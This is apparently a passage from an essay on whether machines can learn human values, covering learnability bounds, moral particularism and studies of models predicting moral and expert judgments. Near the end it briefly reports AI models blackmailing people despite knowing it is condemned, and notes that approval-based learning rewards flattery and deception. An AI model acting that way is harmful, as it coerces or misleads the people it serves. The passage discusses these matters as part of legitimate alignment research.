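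Reversals can still follow a pattern. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny is normally a reason to make it, but not if the remark is also offensive, and the reason is stronger when the mood is too sombre. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that a wise person could judge new cases reliably only if a finite number of considerations affected one another in regular ways. Mark Schroeder replies that people gain knowledge in other fields without such principles, and that the argument exaggerates how far practical wisdom extends.

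The number of examples needed to learn such reversals depends on how many features interact. With one weight for each feature, as in rule A, the VC dimension is 101. It rises to 5,051 if every pair of features can also have its own weight, and to 166,751 if every group of three can too. A learner would need more examples, but not an impossible number. If every combination of features could change the verdict in its own way, the dimension would be 2¹⁰⁰, and people could not learn to make moral judgments from cases either.

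Some particularists hold that no finite formula determines how reasons combine into a verdict. That may be true of what is really right, but it can't be true of people's verdicts, because a finite brain produces them. The formula could still be far too long for anyone to write down. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* distinguishes standards that are short and simple enough for a person to survey from those that aren't. It also uses small neural networks that classify moral cases to question Dancy's suggestion that such networks show how someone could classify cases as particularism requires. Whether Dancy or the paper is right doesn't matter for learnability, because a network that classifies new cases correctly has learned the target even if no one can express what it learned as a principle.

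The argument from patterns is most convincing for the kinds of cases on which people agree, and it gives little reason to expect a definite pattern in cases that divide them. It also shows only that there is something to learn. Learning it may still be infeasible, as it is for Rule C, which also follows a pattern.

### Acquiring values and inferring them

A toddler who bites her brother hears him scream, sees her mother's face and may feel distress herself, while a machine learning from text gets only descriptions of such things. Valiant suggests that a system with human-level abilities would have to learn what humans acquired through evolution as well as experience, and that its training data may have to cover both.

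Text covers some of this, because people write a lot about pain, jealousy and shame. To predict people's verdicts, a machine only has to learn how these feelings affect judgment, not feel them itself. It is at a greater disadvantage with feelings that people rarely put into words.

The child also develops her own values, with a brain much like her mother's, and doesn't have to infer her mother's values by observing her. If everyone were born knowing rule C's key, children would apply the rule perfectly without being taught, yet no machine could feasibly learn it from their verdicts. So a process that runs easily in every child may still be hard to infer from what it produces.

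The best reply is that people constantly infer one another's values. A woman who moves abroad soon learns what offends her neighbours, and friends can usually predict what will hurt each other. People could not live together if each person's values were as hard to work out as an encrypted message is without the key.

This reply is strong but not conclusive. People can use their own reactions as a guide to other people's, and a machine may have no such guide. They also make many mistakes, which others correct by complaining or explaining. But people can learn the preferences of those quite unlike them. Dog owners, for example, soon learn what their dogs enjoy and fear.

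Machines can also make up for a poorer starting point with more examples. A child who heard fifty moral remarks a day for ten years would hear about 180,000. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens would see 100 million moral judgments, more than 500 times as many, if the text contained one for every 100,000 tokens. Each of the child's examples may be more informative, since many concern something she has just done and she can ask why it was wrong.

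The difference in quantity also limits what a machine's success can show about children. May suggests that it would be evidence against Nichols if AI systems failed to learn moral rules under the conditions in which children learn them. If a model learned the rules from trillions of tokens, that would prove they can be learned from text, but Mikhail could still be right that a child hears too little to learn them without inborn help.

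## What trained models have learned about human values

Existing models offer a more direct test of whether machines can learn human values. If some part of those values were infeasible to learn, accuracy at predicting people's judgments would rise as models grew and were trained on more data, then level off below the rate at which people agree with one another. It would level off at 50% for rule C, and at 95% for the woman who decided 90% of her verdicts by simple considerations and the rest by a secret key.

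Such a plateau would be inconclusive. Networks learning small parities stay near chance for a long time, then jump to perfect accuracy, and scores can also level off because the labels are wrong or the learner lacks some information. Human agreement is not an exact ceiling either. Suppose one of two answers is always better, and every judge independently picks it with probability q. Two judges then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If they agree 77% of the time, q is about 0.87, so a machine that always picked the better answer would match a given judge about 87% of the time.

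### Everyday moral judgments

Language models from 2024 or earlier already scored near the maximum on simple moral cases. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, collected people's moral ratings of 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. Nine language models then played a game in which they repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received its rating as a reward. The worst model took an average of 2.9 actions that people rated below 50 out of 100, and most took fewer than one. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the task was too easy to distinguish between the models, presumably because developers had already trained them on human preferences.

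Their main experiments used much simpler learners, to find out what makes values quick to learn. Each learner knew nothing about the actions except a table showing how similar each pair was, and it predicted the rating of a new action from the ratings of similar ones. In the simplest case there are two rated actions, and the new action is equally similar to both. If their ratings differ from the average by y₁ and y₂, the prediction is

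c(y₁ + y₂) / (1 + d),

where c is the new action's similarity to each of them and d is their similarity to each other. Suppose people rate stealing sweets 30 points below average and shoplifting 40 points below, with d = 0.4. A learner whose table gives picking a pocket a similarity of 0.7 to both predicts a rating 35 points below average and avoids it. If the table puts the similarity at 0.1, the prediction is only 5 points below average, and the learner may have to pick a pocket to find out what people think of it.

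Wynn and colleagues took tables of the similarity between 50 actions from 16 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and from several GPT models, which rated pairs of actions directly. They measured how closely each table matched people's similarity ratings. A learner using each table spent 1,000 steps choosing among 25 of the actions and receiving ratings, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback. Learners with more human-like tables chose better-rated actions and fewer immoral ones in both phases.

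The result also held for most of the ten qualities people rated, including honesty and fairness. The clearest exception was difficulty. A human-like table gave no significant advantage in predicting how difficult new actions are, perhaps because difficulty depends so much on the person.

Wynn and colleagues used a control task to check whether human-like tables make a learner better at everything. The reward in this task was the number of characters in the description of the action. A table based on length, rather than the human one, worked best for this task, but it did not help with values. They also gradually shifted the embedding models' tables towards the human one, and every model's performance improved. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between models that differ in many other ways.

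These experiments illustrate why inductive bias matters. Feedback on only 25 actions was enough to give useful predictions about 25 others when the learner already grouped actions roughly as people do. In a simulated version, learners given a badly wrong similarity table did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity. However, all 50 descriptions came from one category of a single dataset, and the raters were English-speaking internet users in the United States. The learners also predicted average ratings, which is easier than predicting what a particular person thinks.

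### Predicting individuals

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) cites studies in which models that captured the majority's choices systematically mispredicted those of minority raters. In another study it cites, the correlation between language models' opinions and people's opinions was up to 0.3 higher for liberal, educated Western groups than for other groups.

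This kind of failure could be mistaken for a limit of learnability. In one of Gârbacea's examples, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. A model that does not know which rater is choosing can predict at most 60% of their choices, however large it is and however many comparisons it trains on. If it knew a few of the person's earlier choices, it might predict nearly all the rest. The 60% limit comes from missing information, so a researcher can test for this kind of failure by giving the model more information about each person. If the difficulty were like rule C's, a longer record of the person's choices would not help.

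Personal information helps in practice. Gârbacea reports that personalized models did 15–30% better than other models on LaMP, a set of tests that use a person's past writing and choices. This result only compares models with each other, so it does not show how close the personalized models came to predicting people as well as people predict themselves.

Averages also become less useful as people differ in more ways. If people split 60–40 on each of directness, formality and level of detail, and the three splits are independent, an answer that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 22% of people. For another 6%, it is wrong on all three. According to Gârbacea, even well-resourced projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of preference judgments, which is not many for describing how billions of people differ.

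### Experts' judgments of research

The scores that look most like a plateau come from a test of professional judgment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models, given two proposals for AI safety research, could tell which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

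To build the test, Baig and colleagues had a language model write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers, with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart.

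Ninety-two pairs are too few to rank models. If the nineteen models in the original test had each chosen by tossing a coin, their scores would typically have ranged from about 40% to 60%. The actual range was 41% to 60%. Fable 5 probably has some skill, because its score rose when it reasoned longer, both when it compared proposals and when it scored them one at a time. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also probably real, although the pairs overlap because they draw on only 50 proposals.

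The labels are also noisy. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion, and to 77% for the pairs in the final test. Some of the early disagreements happened because someone had misread a proposal. Others were about whether a technique would work, which may not be a difference in values.

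How the researchers ran the test also changed Fable 5's score a great deal:

| Version of the test | Agreement with the researchers |
|---|---|
| Two proposals, without the researchers' scoring guide | 46% |
| Two proposals with the guide, little reasoning | 48% |
| Two proposals with the guide, maximum reasoning | 60% |
| One proposal at a time, little reasoning | 46% |
| One proposal at a time, maximum reasoning | 58% |
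| Only pairs that answer different questions | 69% |

The last row implies that Fable 5 matched the researchers on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, since it scored 69% on the other 74 pairs and 60% overall. Random guessing would do that badly less than 2% of the time. The scoring guide asked researchers not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question, but Baig and colleagues found that models often did so anyway. When they removed the question from the prompt, models improved by 17 points on these pairs.

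Such scores would be unexpected if the target were infeasible to learn. A learner facing rule C is right half the time. A learner that is right much less often has found a pattern but is applying it backwards, so reversing its choices would make it more accurate than guessing.

Very capable models may also misjudge what people want in ordinary use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's Astra 6.2 as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what a user wanted, a fault he says people thought was in the past. This is one commentator's impression. But if earlier models were better at this, the cause lies in how developers trained Astra 6.2, since a limit on learning would have stopped the earlier models too.

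A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objects that neither the people nor the models had enough time for a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, while Fable 5 wrote relatively little and could not search the web. Another commenter suggests having models debate one another. The researchers revised their scores after talking to a colleague, but the models had no discussion stage.

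Above all, the test does not vary how much models are trained on experts' judgments, which a search for a learnability limit would require. Some models saw examples of the researchers' preferences in their prompts, which helped GPT-5.6 Sol and hurt Opus 5. Models often drew crude lessons from these examples, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. The whole dataset contains about 540 scores from before the discussions and about 540 from after, far fewer than the 21,000 noisy examples that the earlier bound gives for rule B. A better experiment would train models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 expert judgments and check whether accuracy stopped rising.

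### Judging by results

Models look much better when researchers score them by results instead of agreement with people. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. The study measured how much computing each model needed to match the best human expert's score on each problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

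TasteVal gives the researcher a fixed problem, while TASTE is largely about which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. A model can use feedback from experiments to correct itself, but no measurement directly shows that one safety question matters more than another.

A third test, *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), compared over 90,000 research proposals, which six models generated from papers available in 2025, with the work that the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in their broad directions but fell far behind in their concrete approaches. The test partly measures forecasting, because a brilliant idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly, and researchers' choices also depend on funding, fashion and equipment.

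So there is a gap between models and experts in one kind of judgment, but little evidence that the gap is permanent. That kind of judgment is also very different from the judgments most people mean by human values. People have written about lying, cruelty and fairness for thousands of years, while the question of which experiment would best reveal a deceptive AI system is only a few years old.

### The comparison with faces

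Some people think the success of neural networks has already answered an old worry that human values are so intricate that whatever a machine learned would leave out something vital. In 2022 the AI researcher Katja Grace compared values with human faces. A written description of a face would also leave out a great deal, yet networks trained on photographs produce faces with nothing important missing. Perhaps networks can learn values just as completely.

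Critics reply that producing a typical face is the wrong test. One common method trains two networks together: a generator that produces images and a discriminator that tries to tell them from real photographs. The generator's images usually look like ordinary faces. But a search through all possible images for the one the discriminator rated most face-like would probably find something bizarre. A powerful AI system that pursued a learned score for good outcomes would be conducting that kind of search, and would risk exploiting the score's mistakes, as best-of-N sampling does.

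This reply leaves much of Grace's argument intact. Her comparison concerned whether a network can learn a complicated human concept without omitting anything important, and face generators show that it can. A model that is accurate in ordinary cases can still fail under optimization, but that failure concerns how a system uses what it has learned. Defenders of the comparison also doubt that a safe system needs a score that stays reliable under unlimited search. The system might instead choose the sort of plan a decent person would ordinarily choose, much as a face generator produces ordinary faces.

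Another reply is that the comparison addresses a problem nobody had, because a superintelligent system would obviously understand human values, just as it would understand physics, but would have no reason to care about them. The history is less clear. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky described the real problem as one of communication, because no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good", which sounds like a worry about learning. But other participants in the debate remember "it will know but not care" as the standard view soon afterwards, and dispute that Yudkowsky ever expected such a system to be too stupid to understand.

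Developers can use a model's understanding of human values to shape its goals only if the model acquires that understanding while they can still change the model. The evidence from everyday judgments is encouraging, since models could avoid widely condemned actions long before they could do most human work. Sceptics answer that this is not yet an understanding of goodness, because people's values can change considerably on reflection. A model of what people approve of would also include flattery and successful deception, since these win approval too. A learner needs different data, or at least an assumption about which reactions count, to separate approval that people would stand by from approval they were tricked into giving.

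### Knowing values and acting on them

A model can predict that people would condemn blackmail and still blackmail someone. In the experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 described earlier, training on a small set of advice conversations nearly eliminated such misbehaviour. The training probably changed how the model applied what it already knew, rather than teaching it for the first time that blackmail is wrong.

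Developers need to know how training on one value affects behaviour that involves others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues measured this for 66 values from Anthropic's constitution in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026). They trained copies of four open models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, on one value at a time. They then tested each copy on thousands of situations in which two values supported different actions.

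Suppose the original model follows a value in a share a of the situations that involve it, and the trained copy does so in a share b. Liu and colleagues define the effect of the training as

(b − a) / (1 − a) if b is at least a, and (b − a) / a otherwise.

If training on kindness raised honesty from 60% to 80%, the effect would be 0.5, because that closes half of the gap to 100%. If honesty fell from 60% to 45%, the effect would be −0.25. The similarity between two values' descriptions hardly predicted how training on one affected the other, with a correlation of 0.05.

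The best predictions of how training on one value affects another came from the models' internal activity. In one method, researchers record the average difference in a model's internal activity between processing answers that support a value and answers that go against it, then compare these differences for two values. The best methods of this kind reached a correlation of 0.45 with the actual effects. The highest possible correlation was 0.89, because a similarity measure gives the same score in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty differently from how training on honesty affects kindness.

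A correlation of 0.45 is useful for guessing which side effects to check first, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Liu and colleagues also found that different models represent the relationships between values in very similar ways, with an average correlation of 0.84. The models seem to have learned a common structure from their data. But they all trained on similar text, so we can't infer from their similarity that people organize their values in the same way.

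Training on one value can also have harmful side effects. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. This is a serious problem, but it differs from the one in the hardness theorems. No feasible amount of training on rule C's verdicts would help a network predict new ones. By contrast, training Liu and colleagues' models on a single value consistently moved them towards that value, though it changed their other values in unexpected ways.

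A researcher could test whether a model misbehaves from ignorance by showing it a record of its own misconduct, with the names changed, and asking how people would judge the behavior. If the model failed to predict that people would object, it would need to learn more about human values. If it predicted their objections accurately and then did the same thing again, more examples of human judgments would probably not help.
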